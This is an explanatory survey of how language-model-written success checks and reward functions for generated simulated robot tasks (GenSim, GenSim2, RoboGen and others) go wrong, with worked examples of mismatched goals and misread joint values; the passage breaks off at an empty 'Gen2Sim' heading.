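# Success checks written by language models for generated robot tasks

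## What a generated robot task contains and what its success check does

Simulated robot learning trains and tests robot control programs in a physics simulator, a program that computes how objects such as a robot arm, a bowl and a cabinet would move and touch. At the end of each attempt at a task, a piece of code called the success check reads the simulator state (the exact positions, joint angles and contacts held in memory) and returns true if the robot has done the task and false otherwise. People write most of these checks by hand, but since 2023 some robot-learning systems have used a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, to invent the task and write its check. The results of these generated checks determine which recordings a robot learns from and which success rates its makers publish.

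Researchers use simulation because real robots are slow and costly to practise with. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboCasa365* that real-world datasets cover few kinds of task, and that real-world tests take time and suffer from experimental noise. Their simulated benchmark has 365 household tasks in 2,500 kitchens, with 612 hours of demonstrations by people and 1,615 hours generated by software. A person watching eight hours a day would need about nine months to see all of it, so code does most of the judging at this scale.

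### The parts of a task

The instruction "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" is almost exactly a task that robots practise in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the LIBERO version, one of the longer tasks in the set, as putting a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closing it.

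The instruction is only a sentence, and a program called the task code turns it into something a robot can attempt. The code builds the scene (a table, a cabinet with drawers, a bowl), sets the starting state and defines the goal. The starting state is usually a range of positions, and each attempt, or rollout, draws new ones from it. Liu and colleagues print the whole file for a closely related task, in which the robot opens the top drawer and puts the bowl in it. The bowl starts anywhere within a 5 cm square on the table, and the cabinet anywhere within a 2 cm square. The goal requires both that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is in it.

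Liu and colleagues write a task as a pair (μ₀, g), where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and g is a function that takes a simulator state and returns 0 or 1. The robot and the laws of motion stay the same from task to task, so a language model that writes both μ₀ and g writes everything that makes one task different from another. Industrial tools divide a task into slightly more parts. The *Task* page in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab Arena documentation lists a success condition, a failure condition that ends an attempt early (for example, when an object falls off the table), a reset action that restores the scene, and the quantities to measure.

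For the drawer, a success check can be as short as this:

```python
def success(state):
    low, high = state.interior("drawer")    # opposite corners of the space inside
    centre = state.centre("bowl")           # x, y, z of the middle of the bowl
    inside = all(l <= c <= h for l, c, h in zip(low, centre, high))
    closed = state.joint("drawer") < 0.01   # metres the drawer sticks out
    return inside and closed
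```

The function checks whether the middle of the bowl is within the box-shaped space inside the drawer and the drawer sticks out by less than one centimetre. It does not check whether the bowl is upright, whether its rim also fits in the drawer, or whether the robot knocked over a plate on the way.

Checks that people write for serious use are not much more elaborate. Stanford BEHAVIOR's *Inside* test, part of a simulator called OmniGibson, also tests only whether a single point, the middle of the box that encloses the object, lies in the container. A spoon that leans out of a mug can pass. The same source file has a much stricter routine for placing an object in a container when a scene is set up. It discards a placement if the object cuts into a wall, touches nothing within half a second, or pushes the container out of position, but the *Inside* test applies none of these conditions when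 it judges a robot.

OmniGibson's test for open furniture, also from Stanford BEHAVIOR, compares the position of each joint with a threshold and normally counts the object as open if any joint is past it. A cabinet with three drawers therefore counts as closed only when all three are shut. A robot that puts the bowl away correctly will still fail if a different drawer was open from the start and stays open.

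A yes-or-no check gives a robot little to learn from, because it returns the same zero whether the robot dropped the bowl just beside the drawer or never moved. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, therefore usually relies on a reward function, code that gives the robot a number at every step. For the drawer task, the number might rise as the gripper nears the bowl, as the bowl nears the drawer, and as the drawer slides shut. Training changes the robot's behaviour to increase the total. However, a robot can collect a large total without finishing the task, for example by holding the bowl over the drawer for a long time.

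The other way to teach a robot is with demonstrations. Liu and colleagues replace the reward function with g and supply 50 recordings of each task, made by people steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. A scripted demonstrator, a program that performs the task using the simulator state, can produce recordings without people. The robot learns a policy from the recordings, here a neural network that maps camera images and the instruction to arm movements. To test a policy, Liu and colleagues run it 20 times, for at most 600 steps each, and report the share of successes. In experiments by Nasiriany and colleagues, the best of four policies averaged 20.0% success over 50 tasks after training on many tasks at once. Such success rates are calculated only from what the success checks returned.

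### Right and wrong verdicts

A success check can pass or fail a robot's attempt, and either verdict can be right or wrong given the instruction, so there are four possible outcomes. In the table, both wrong verdicts come from a single mistyped number in the code above.

| Outcome | Did the robot follow the instruction? | Check returns | In the drawer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | Yes | True | The bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is shut |
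| False acceptance | No | True | The threshold reads 0.10 instead of 0.01, and the drawer stands 8 cm open with the bowl in it |
| Right rejection | No | False | The bowl is on the floor |
| False rejection | Yes | False | The threshold reads 0.001, and the drawer is shut as far as it will go, which leaves it 2 mm out |

Loosening a success check's threshold reduces false rejections but lets in more false acceptances. The harm from a false acceptance depends on how the check is used. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that language models write for robots, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that a false acceptance during operation only ends one attempt too early, but that optimisation can amplify the same error when the check serves as a training reward.

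### Rewards that people's own measures judged

Language models were first used in this work to write rewards. Three well-known systems from that period, Language to Rewards, Eureka and Text2Reward, are often listed with systems that generate whole tasks. But in these three, people defined both the tasks and the measure of success, which matters a great deal for the reliability of the results.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 choose weights and target values for a set of ready-made reward terms. A motion planner then searched for movements that scored well. The researchers devised the 17 tasks, for a four-legged robot and an arm with a five-fingered hand, and wrote down what should happen in each. When told to lift an object to 0.5 m, the robot had to keep it above 0.4 m for one second. When told to "open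 the drawer", it had to pull the drawer fully open.

One of their comparisons shows how such a criterion can reveal a faulty reward. In the full system, the model first described the motion in words and then wrote the reward. Without the description, its rewards for opening the drawer often included a term for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle. The robot failed, and the results showed this because the criterion did not depend on the faulty reward.

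*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) separates the reward used in training from the measure of success. It searches for the reward code R that maximizes F, a measure of how well a policy trained in simulation with R does the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates for R in each of five rounds, and before each new round it received the scores and training statistics of its best attempt. F came with the benchmarks, and for 20 of the 29 tasks it was a yes-or-no test of success. The generated rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. This comparison is informative because F scored both sets of policies, independently of the rewards used to train them.

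Ma and colleagues also concede that F may not match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may have no F at all. They therefore replaced F with a person, who described in words how a simulated humanoid's running should improve. The model revised its reward in response, and 20 people unfamiliar with the project compared videos of the results. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the person's comments, though it ran a little more slowly.

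In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model write complete reward programs for 17 manipulation tasks from two existing benchmarks. On 13 of them, policies trained with these rewards had success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of policies trained with expert-written rewards. Six further tasks, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot, had no expert-written reward. For these, the researchers watched 100 rollouts of each task and agreed on whether each one succeeded. The success rates were between 94% and 100%.

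Measures that people write can also be poor. In BIRD, a 2026 comparison of reward-writing methods described by Li and colleagues, nine of 67 walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but two human raters found all nine unnatural. Still, if a model misunderstands a task while writing its reward, that mistake does not affect a measure that somebody else wrote earlier.

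Generated tasks lack this protection because the model writes the instruction, the task code and the measure of success. Early examples are GenSim, which defines success by target positions in the task code, and RoboGen, which uses reward functions in place of a success check. If a policy succeeds in 90% of its rollouts, it has satisfied the model's code in 90% of them, but there is no external F to measure how often it followed the instruction.

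Some projects fall between the two arrangements. For RoboCasa365, language models proposed household activities and then a blueprint for each task, with its name, description, objects and sequence of skills. Nasiriany and colleagues then wrote the task code themselves, so the success checks do not count as generated, even though the task ideas came from models.

### What a test of a generated check can establish

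Li and colleagues ask separately whether a generated task runs, whether a robot can complete it, and whether completing it achieves what its maker intended. The same questions apply to the check. Let g be the generated check, which gives a verdict on a state of the simulator, and let g* be the verdict a careful reader of the instruction would give on the same state.

It is easy to find out whether g runs, because executing it either returns a value or produces an error message, which can go straight back to the model for repair. Xie and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate of their reward code from 10% to nearly zero. However, running without errors doesn't show that a check tests for success, since one containing only the line "return True" would also run without errors.

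Showing that a robot can satisfy g takes more work, because a robot has to get from a starting state to a state in which g returns true. One success is enough to show this, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible or the robot's controller may be too weak. Li and colleagues quote figures from GenSim2, a successor to GenSim, showing that 94% of its simpler generated tasks ran without error but only 78% were solvable in practice. For RoboGen, the corresponding figures were 94% and 58%.

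Satisfying g amounts to following the instruction if g and g* agree on the states that rollouts actually reach. This is the hardest of the three to test automatically, because nobody has written g* down. An interpreter can detect a crash, and a simulator can detect that g has become true, but neither contains the meaning of the instruction. A program that supplies the meaning must first interpret the instruction, and that interpretation also needs checking.

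The sentence may also leave open which states count as success. Li and colleagues give the example of how far a drawer must open, which an instruction rarely states. When Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, the instruction did not say which way up, and a user had to watch the result and add that detail. In the bowl-and-drawer task, readers could reasonably differ over whether a gap of 8 mm counts as closed or whether an upside-down bowl is acceptable, so even g* has no single value on such states.

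The worst case is a shared error, where the task code and the check contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose that the simulator records a shut drawer as 0 and a fully open one as 0.25, and that the model has these the wrong way round. To start the task with the drawer open, it writes 0, so the drawer starts shut. To check that the drawer is closed at the end, it requires a value above 0.24. A scripted demonstrator with the same goal opens the drawer, puts the bowl in and stops, and the check returns true. A robot that goes on to close the drawer, as the instruction requires, ends at 0 and fails. The code runs without error and the demonstrator can succeed every time, so neither of the easier tests reveals the error. A person who watched one of the recordings would notice the open drawer immediately.

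## GenSim: success defined by target positions in the task code

In GenSim, the language model writes task code that lists where each object should end up, with no separate success check. A scripted demonstrator moves the objects to the listed places, and a scoring function compares their positions with the same list. A single mistake in the list can therefore cause the same error in both the demonstration and the score.

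*GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) started from ten human-written tabletop tasks and used GPT-4 to generate more than 100 new ones. In these tasks, a simulated arm, usually with a suction gripper, moves blocks, balls and cylinders into bowls, onto pallets or into marked zones. Each action is a push or a pick-and-place, specified by two gripper positions.

### From a description to task code

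The first prompt gives the model the available objects, some sample tasks, the names of tasks it has already produced, and a few bad tasks with the reasons they are bad. The model replies with a task name, a one-sentence description and the objects the task needs. The model invents the task itself in exploratory mode, while in goal-directed mode a user supplies a name, such as "build-car", and the model fills in the rest.

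Next, the model chooses reference tasks from the task library, which holds the human-written tasks and the generated ones that GenSim has accepted so far. For a task about building an arch, it picked four files, including one for another arch and one for a block tower. The model then writes the task code, using the chosen files as examples. The code is a Python class that contains the instruction, the scene and the goals, so a single reply from the model defines both the robot's instruction and the conditions for success. Wang and colleagues set the model's randomness high for the description, to get varied ideas, and to zero for the code.

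The class can be short because it inherits most of its behaviour. *Ravens* is a set of ten human-written tabletop tasks, each with a scripted demonstrator and a reward function that gives partial credit. CLIPort later added instructions to such tasks. GenSim's tasks use this library's demonstrator and scoring function, with small changes to accommodate the way the model tends to write code. The only part of the success check that the model writes is the arguments to one function, `add_goal`.

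### The goal call

A task can call `add_goal` once or many times, and each call adds one goal to a list. These are the arguments that matter most for success:

| Argument | What the model supplies |
|---|---|
| `objs` | The objects that the goal is about |
| `matches` | A table with a row for each object and a column for each target, where a 1 means that the object may go to that target |
| `targ_poses` | The targets, each with a position and a rotation |
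| `metric` | "pose", to compare objects with targets, or "zone", to measure how much of the objects lies inside an area |
| `step_max_reward` | The goal's share of the total reward, which is 1 for the whole task |

With the "pose" metric, a goal with *n* objects and a share *r* earns

*r* × (number of objects that are at a target allowed to them) / *n*.

An object is at a target if it is less than 1 cm away horizontally and its rotation is less than 15 degrees off. The model can use another argument to declare symmetries, such as a square block looking the same after a quarter turn. The library raises the distance limit to 5 cm if the instruction contains the word "bowl", and to 2 cm if it contains "rope". Once the score for a goal is within 0.01 of its full share, the library deletes that goal and moves on to the next. The task is done when no goals remain or the total score passes 0.99.

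The scripted demonstrator reads the same objects, table and targets from the first entry in the same list. It calls the same matching function as the score to find which objects are not yet in place, picks one up, and carries it to the nearest target that the table allows. Neither the demonstrator nor the score uses the meaning of the instruction, which matters only to the policy that later learns from the recordings.

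### The four-corner pyramid

Wang and colleagues print the full code of a generated task called "FourCornerPyramidChallenge", which is also among the sample tasks in the conference slides for *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2024). The instruction is to build a pyramid of blocks in each zone, with the colours red, blue, green and yellow from bottom to top.

The code places four zones on the table and adds 16 blocks, first four red ones, then four blue, four green and four yellow. It defines six spots relative to the centre of a zone: three in a bottom row, two in a second row, and one on top. Condensed, the rest of the code does this:

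```python
targets = [locate(spot, zone) for spot in spots for zone in zones]   # 6 x 4 = 24
for i in range(4):
    add_goal(objs=blocks[4*i : 4*i+4],
             targ_poses=targets[4*i : 4*i+4],
             step_max_reward=1/4)
```

Python treats the first `for` in the top line as the outer loop. The list therefore begins with the first spot in all four zones, continues with the second spot in all four zones, and so on. Each goal then takes the next four blocks and the next four targets, which gives this result:

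| Targets in the list | Spot in each zone | Height of the target | Blocks that go there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Bottom row, one end | 3 cm | Red |
| 5–8 | Bottom row, middle | 3 cm | Blue |
| 9–12 | Bottom row, other end | 3 cm | Green |
| 13–16 | Second row, between the first two | 8 cm | Yellow |
| 17–20 | Second row, between the last two | 8 cm | None |
| 21–24 | Top | 13 cm | None |

In every zone, the red, blue and green blocks stand side by side, and the yellow block rests on the red and the blue. This doesn't match the instruction, because no reading of "from bottom to top" puts red, blue and green on the same level. The instruction is also awkward, since a colour sequence with one block per colour describes a column, not a pyramid.

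The demonstrator carries the red blocks to the first spot in each zone, and the score rises to 0.25. After the blue, green and yellow blocks the score is 1, so the check falsely accepts the recording as a success. The check falsely rejects a robot that follows the colour order and builds a column in the middle of each zone. Its red blocks are 5 cm from their targets, so the first goal adds nothing to the score, the task never moves on to the later goals, and the score stays at 0. If the robot happens to build its columns on the red targets, the check still falsely rejects it, because the blue blocks are then 5 cm from their targets and the score stops at 0.25.

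Swapping the two loops would not fix the task. The list would have all six spots in one zone before any in the next, and each goal would still take four targets. The first zone would get four red blocks and two blue ones, the second would get two blue and four green, the third would get four yellow, and the fourth would get none.

The six spots almost certainly come from a human-written task in the library, *stack block pyramid*, which has the same coordinates in the same order. That task builds one pyramid from six blocks and has a separate goal for each row, with three, two and one targets. Each row also has its own instruction, which names the colours in that row. The generated code uses the same coordinates but splits the list into groups of four, which don't match the rows and don't divide evenly into six spots.

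The human-written part of the check also has gaps. Its matching function compares horizontal positions and rotation but ignores height. Even if someone corrected the target list to put all four colours in one column, a column in reverse order would also earn the full score, given a few more steps for the remaining goals to clear. A model can therefore write an instruction about vertical order that the scoring function cannot test. The function also doesn't track which targets are taken, so four red blocks piled on one target complete the red goal and leave three zones without any red. The demonstrator never piles blocks this way, because it crosses off each target as it fills it, but a learned policy might.

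### What GenSim's filters test

A generated task must pass three automatic filters. Its syntax must be valid Python, the code must run without an error (such as a reference to an object file that does not exist), and the demonstrator must reach every goal and collect the full reward. The ordering mistake in the pyramid would pass all three, because the demonstrator follows the faulty list.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not capture mismatches between the instruction and the task's behaviour, and they describe several. In one task, the instruction is to place each cylinder on the stand of the same colour, but the code stacks as many cylinders as possible on the same block. Another task is described as stacking bowls from largest to smallest, but its code contains no stacking. The model also mentioned ideas such as "ascending size" without implementing them in the code.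 In the published file *build_two_circles.py*, the description specifies 10 red and 10 blue blocks, but the instruction specifies 6 of each.

After the demonstrations, GenSim asks the model to review its own task. It gives the model the description, the code and the tasks already in the library, and asks whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code does what the description says. GenSim sends this prompt three times and accepts the task only if the answers agree.

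Such a review can find an ordering error. One generated task told the robot to move L-shaped blocks into new holes so that the colours ran red, blue, green and yellow from left to right. One review found that the code placed the holes at random and added the goals in the order of a colour list, regardless of where the holes were. The pyramid had a similar error. Another review rejected the same L-shaped block task only because it was too similar to an existing one. The vote combines rejections for both reasons, and Wang and colleagues do not count how often it caught a mismatch, so it is unknown how well the vote tests the goals. If the pyramid went through the vote, as the procedure prescribes, at least one review missed its error.

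### Three people review 30 tasks

In the last filter, a person watches a video of the demonstration and answers yes or no. To measure how much work this takes, Wang and colleagues generated 30 tasks and gave them to three people with different amounts of experience in robot simulation.

| Reviewer | Average time per task | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 seconds | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5.1 seconds | 0.63 |
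| 3 | 17.4 seconds | 0.41 |

The tasks had already produced complete demonstrations, so the automatic filters had found nothing wrong with them. Even the most lenient reviewer turned down a fifth. If all three judged the same tasks, at most 41% satisfied everyone, and the first and third reviewers must have disagreed on at least 39% of the tasks, or about 12 of the 30. (No whole number out of 30 gives 0.41, so the third reviewer may have judged slightly fewer.)

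These figures are not error rates for the goals. The reviewers usually looked at whether the robot's actions matched the instruction, but the question also covered whether the task was meaningful and interesting, so a correct but dull task could fail. A reviewer could also miss a real mismatch, which seems quite possible in five seconds of video with 16 coloured blocks. Wang and colleagues call the pass rates subjective and report only averages, so readers cannot tell which tasks the reviewers disagreed on or why. The reviewers also saw only successful demonstrations, so they could not notice false rejections.

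*On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (2024), an outside evaluation, used a vision-language judge to compare GenSim with RoboGen and a third system, BBSEA. GenSim's scenes matched their descriptions best, but the judge gave its tasks low marks for completion. The paper attributes much of this to a lack of overhead camera images, which made it hard for the judge to recognise that a task was complete. The low marks are therefore poor evidence against GenSim's goals.

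The generated tasks were still useful for training despite mismatched goals. Policies trained on one task at a time averaged 75.8% success on generated tasks and 76.6% on human-written ones. The goal lists determined these success rates, so a policy that learned to put red, blue and green in a row would do well on the pyramid task. The tests on a real robot arm are better evidence because there was no simulator state to check against a goal list. Wang and colleagues tested policies on 12 real tasks, ten times each, after a little extra training on real examples. A policy first trained on 70 generated tasks succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 39.2% for one first trained only on CLIPort's tasks.

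One reason may be that a mistaken task still teaches the arm to pick up the right object and put it down accurately. Wang and colleagues also observe that an error in the instruction has no visible effect when a policy trains on a single task. The policy can ignore an instruction that never changes. They expect such errors may matter when one policy trains on many tasks and needs the instruction to tell them apart.

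### Completed tasks that miss the prompt

GenSim's three automatic measures became a benchmark for other systems. *FACTORSIM* (Sun, Harini and colleagues, 2024) used them on 50 of GenSim's tasks. Its system splits a long prompt into steps and shows the model only the parts of the simulation that each step needs. A generated task counted as completed if the scripted demonstrator collected 99% of the reward in half of its attempts.

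Sun and colleagues found this measure imperfect, because a task that the demonstrator completes may still not be what the prompt asked for. For a task called "build a wheel", a method might write goals that arrange blocks into something that looks nothing like a wheel, and the demonstrator would still collect the reward for building it. They therefore added a human pass rate, inspecting each task that ran without error to see whether its specification matched the prompt. FactorSim did better than GenSim's methods on the human pass rate and on running without error.

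The completion measure can also fail valid tasks. Completion rates were low for every method, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the demonstrator's limits. In one valid task, filling a container with balls, the balls often rolled out of the demonstrator's view. In the library's code, when the demonstrator has no object in view to pick up, it empties the goal list and skips the demonstration. An empty goal list also makes the library's `done` function return true, so a system that relied on this function alone would record a success. GenSim and FactorSim avoid this error because they check the reward.

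FactorSim's main experiments, on eight simple video games, include a direct test of checks that a model writes for itself. Sun and colleagues wrote tests by hand that pressed keys and clicked the mouse in each generated game and checked whether its state changed correctly. One of the methods they compared, AgentCoder, has one copy of the model write tests and another revise the code until it passes them. AgentCoder with GPT-4 passed an average of 32% of the handwritten tests, GPT-4 with a single prompt and no tests of its own passed 35%, and FactorSim with GPT-4 passed 64%. Sun and colleagues attribute AgentCoder's poor result to its own tests, which were often incorrect or impossible to satisfy and so gave the model misleading feedback. The games are not robot tasks, but unlike GenSim's own evaluation, the comparison uses human-written tests that the model never saw.

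### Running and being solved in GenSim2

*GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to objects with moving parts, such as laptops, safes and drawers. A list of positions on a table is not enough for these, because the arm has to approach a lid or handle at the right angle and then follow its motion. GenSim2 therefore gives images of the scene to GPT-4V, a model that accepts image input, and has it write constraints on labelled points of the object. A motion planner turns the constraints into a movement.

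The paper reports two rates for the generated tasks. The execution rate is the share that get through the whole process without an error, and the solution rate is the share that the system then solves. Section 1 gives the figures for single-step tasks. Longer tasks, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it, were harder for every method. The last column below divides the solution rate by the execution rate.

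| Tasks | System | Ran without error | Solved | Solved, among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | GenSim2 | 94% | 78% | 83% |
| Single-step | RoboGen | 94% | 58% | 62% |
| Long | GenSim2, built from existing tasks | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Long | GenSim2, built from scratch with GPT-4 | 83% | 54% | 65% |
| Long | GenSim2, built from scratch with OpenAI's o1 | 87% | 60% | 69% |
| Long | RoboGen | 76% | 43% | 57% |

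Building a long task out of existing ones made it much more likely to run, but the three GenSim2 methods solved nearly the same share of the tasks that ran, between 65% and 69%. Hua and colleagues say that when the system combined existing tasks, most failures occurred where one step had to follow another.

Reporting a solution rate alongside the execution rate is a clear improvement, because the two systems would have looked equal on single-step tasks by execution rate alone. But the solution rate depends on the solver as much as on the task, and a solved task may still have goals that do not match its instruction. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Hua and colleagues did not have people rate that match.

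They also tried letting GPT-4V judge the planned movements and reject them. It sometimes gave irrelevant answers, which they attributed to its poor understanding of three-dimensional scenes. Making a new task still involved people and took about four minutes.

Hua and colleagues attribute RoboGen's lower solution rates to its training method. RoboGen has a language model write a reward function for each task, then trains a policy by trial and error. They consider this more fragile than GenSim2's method, which plans most movements in detail.

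## RoboGen: reward functions that stand in for a success check

Unlike GenSim, RoboGen has no list of target positions. It uses each generated reward function twice, first to train the robot and then to choose among the finished attempts. A mistake in the reward function can therefore affect both what the robot learns and which attempt the system keeps.

*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) covers a much wider range of behaviour than GenSim. The gallery on its project page shows arms that open microwaves and flush toilets, legged robots that do backflips and kick footballs, and dough shaped like a baguette. The tasks most relevant here are those in which an arm moves a hinge, slide or knob, because their rewards depend on what the simulator's joint angles mean.

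### From an object's joints to a reward

The process starts with an object, such as a refrigerator. GPT-4 receives a description of its links (the rigid parts) and joints (the hinges and slides that connect them), then proposes tasks that an arm could do with it and names the links and joints each task needs. In a refrigerator example from the prompts, one link is a door, and the robot must move its joint to reach the item inside.

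GPT-4 then describes the rest of the scene, including any other objects the task needs and where they should be. In response to a separate prompt, it gives the starting value of each joint involved. These values matter as much as the reward, because a robot can't learn to open a door that is already open.

Next, GPT-4 splits the task into subtasks. Storing food in a refrigerator might become grasping the door, opening it, grasping the food, moving it inside and letting go. For each subtask, GPT-4 either calls a ready-made action, such as a grasp, or writes a reward function. It also chooses whether the robot should learn or plan the movement using reinforcement learning, motion planning or trajectory optimization. Trajectory optimization repeatedly adjusts a whole movement to improve its result and suits soft materials such as dough.

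For reinforcement learning, the prompt contains three example reward functions and a list of functions that read the simulator state. The generated code can look up the position of the gripper or the angle of a door, for instance, but it doesn't refer back to the instruction.

### How the system chooses between attempts

In tasks with several subtasks, *RoboGen* uses the reward in place of a success check to decide which state the next subtask starts from. It runs the learning for each subtask eight times and picks the end state with the highest reward.

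If the reward ranks end states correctly, the extra runs greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose each run independently has a 30% chance of opening the refrigerator. The chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, and choosing the end state with the highest reward selects a successful run whenever there is one. If the reward is reversed, the same procedure selects the run in which the door is least open.

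Choosing the run with the highest reward also differs from a success check because it always selects a run. If all eight runs fail to open the refrigerator door, one still has the highest reward, and the next subtask begins with the door closed. A success check would return false for all eight and could stop the process there.

The prompt for GPT-4 to write rewards also includes a request for a success test, which the code returns with the reward for each subtask. *RoboGen* never mentions these tests in its main text, and the rule for choosing among the eight end states uses only the reward.

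A reward also has no built-in threshold for success. A reward of −0.2 might mean a finished task in one function and a total failure in another. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, whose first author, Feng Chen, also worked on RoboGen, the evaluators trained one policy on each of several groups of generated tasks. GenSim's scores needed no conversion because 1.0 always means success, but RoboGen's raw rewards could be on any scale, so the evaluators had to convert them into success rates to interpret them.

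The RoboGen team had a person watch videos of the results to determine the success rates in its tables, whereas GenSim had relied on the model's own goal lists. The viewer could mark a robot as failing even if it earned a high reward for doing the opposite of its instruction. However, the viewer had no part in the automatic choice between end states.

### Nineteen failures in 155 tasks

The team also inspected 155 generated tasks for mistakes in GPT-4's output and found 19 failures (12%). Thirteen came from the scene, and the other six came from the division into subtasks or the reward. Those six are just under 4% of the tasks, which is low for code that nobody had corrected, although the figure comes from the people who built the system.

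Their table of failures describes the individual cases. Five of them bear directly on how a reward or a starting state can go wrong:

| Task | Part at fault | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window halfway | Starting state | The joint value did not mean what GPT-4 took it to mean |
| A task with eyeglasses | Starting state | The same kind of misreading |
| Fold a chair | Reward | The reward favoured unfolding |
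| Unfold a chair | Reward | GPT-4 misread the same kind of joint |
| Knock on the door | Reward | A knock is a movement, and the reward looks at one state at a time |

The first four cases come from the same mistake as Section 1's drawer example, misreading what a joint's value means. RoboGen deals with this by instructing GPT-4, in the prompts for both starting angles and rewards, to assume that the joint's lower limit is the object's natural or closed state.

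The rule works for an ordinary cabinet door whose angle is 0 when shut, but it can fail for a folding chair. Suppose the designer of the 3D model drew the chair folded flat, so that its hinge angle is 0 when folded and 1.5 radians when the chair is ready to sit on. Most people would call the unfolded position natural. If GPT-4 agrees and follows the rule, it takes 0 to mean unfolded and 1.5 to mean folded. Its reward for folding the chair then increases as the angle approaches 1.5, so the robot learns to unfold it. With the reward for unfolding, the robot would learn to fold the chair.

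This explanation is a reconstruction, but it would produce exactly the failure in the table. The same misreading could also affect both the starting position and the reward. GPT-4 would set the hinge to 0 to start the folding task with the chair unfolded, but 0 is really the folded position. The robot could then unfold the chair and earn the full reward, and the rising reward curve would look like successful learning.

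The window task is different because halfway is the same position from either end. If GPT-4 confuses open with closed, a reward for reaching the middle of the joint's range is still right, but the window would start wide open instead of shut, and the robot would have to half close it. Any check that looked only at the end state would accept the attempt, because the window would end up halfway open as instructed. A person who watched the whole video would see the window move the wrong way.

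The problem with the eyeglasses was also in the starting state. Two of the four joint-angle cases are therefore among the 13 scene failures, and the other two are among the six failures of decomposition or reward. Counting only the reward errors would miss half of the joint-angle problems.

### Why a knock is hard to reward

"Knock on the door" fails for another reason. To knock, a robot has to touch the door, move its hand away and touch it again. A typical reward function uses only the current positions of objects and has no record of what happened before.

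Let *a* be the reward when the hand touches the door and *b* the reward when it is a few centimetres away. A robot that spends half its time in each position earns an average of (*a* + *b*)/2 per step, which cannot exceed the larger of *a* and *b*. The robot therefore does better by keeping its hand pressed against the door if *a* is larger, or by never touching the door if *b* is larger. If the two are equal, knocking earns no more than standing still. Including the positions in between does not help, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

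The same argument applies to other back-and-forth movements, such as shaking a bottle or waving. Including speed in the reward avoids part of the problem, since a robot cannot keep its hand moving quickly towards the door. A better solution is to add a record of past events to the state, such as a counter that goes up each time the hand touches the door after leaving it. The reward can then depend on whether the count has reached three.

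Choosing between end states has the same difficulty. After a successful knock, the door is where it was before, and the hand may be too, so comparing eight final states cannot show which of the eight robots knocked unless the simulator has recorded the knocks.

### What inspection can miss

Someone reading the code can easily spot a reward with the wrong sign once they know which end of the joint is open, but badly weighted terms are harder to see. A reward usually adds several terms, such as one for bringing the gripper near a handle and one for opening the door. Even if each term is sensible, the sum can favour holding the handle of a half-open door over opening it fully, and this may become clear only after training.

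The classification may also hide some reward errors. The 13 scene failures and six other failures add up to 19, so each task seems to count only once. A task with both a bad scene and a bad reward would probably count under the scene. The 4% figure would then understate the error rate for rewards, even if the team recognised every fault they looked at.

Two tasks, "Open Window Halfway" and "Unfold Chair", appear both in the table of failures and in a separate table of learning success rates. These could be different generated versions with the same name, or tasks that somebody repaired before training. The gallery on the *RoboGen* project page also includes "Fold the chair", "Collapse chair" and "Slide window halfway" among its learned skills. So the system could end up with working versions of such tasks, but a reward that is correct for one chair may be wrong for another whose 3D model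 has its joint limits reversed.

The best-known success figure in *RoboGen*, an average of 0.774, covers only tasks "with correct training supervisions". Tasks that the inspection found to have faulty rewards were already excluded, so the figure estimates how often learning works when the reward is right and doesn't measure how often that is the case.

The inspection found no fault in 136 of 155 tasks, or 88%. If learning succeeded on all of those at the same average rate of 77.4%, the whole process would succeed roughly 68% of the time (0.88 × 0.774). The true figure could well be lower, because this estimate assumes that the tasks in the two samples are equally hard and that the inspection missed nothing. RoboGen's solution rates were lower on the different tasks in GenSim2's comparison.

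People who watch the videos do not always see a clear success either. For *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, 18 robotics researchers rated how completely the robot had done each of ten published RoboGen tasks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average over the ten was 7.4, but two tasks that had done well in RoboGen's own table scored much lower:

| Task | Learning success in RoboGen's table | Average rating by 18 researchers, out of 10 |
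|---|---|---|
| Extend Display Screen | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Close the Oven Door | 0.83 | 4.8 |

The two columns measure different things, and the researchers may have watched different runs. An average of 5.1 could mean that everyone saw a screen extended about halfway, or that half of them saw a complete success and half saw a failure. Still, 18 specialists should have given a higher average to a task with a perfect success rate. One possible reason for the gap is that the instruction doesn't specify how far the screen has to extend, so the original judge may have accepted less than the later raters wanted.

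The same evaluation found other weaknesses in RoboGen's tasks that a reward check would not reveal. Objects often collided as they loaded into the scene, leaving it cluttered and hard to recognise. All recorded attempts at a task began from the same starting state, and policies trained on 40 of these recordings per group never succeeded when the evaluators varied the scenes. The evaluators attributed this failure to the identical starting states and the poor quality of the learned movements, so it is not evidence that the rewards were wrong.

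In 2024, the evaluators generated new tasks with RoboGen's released code. A vision-language judge gave these tasks higher completion scores than the published ones, even though RoboGen's team had filtered the published tasks before release. The evaluators credited newer language models, which wrote more reasonable objectives. The 2023 failure counts may therefore overstate the error rate of the same process with a later model.

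### Gen2Sim

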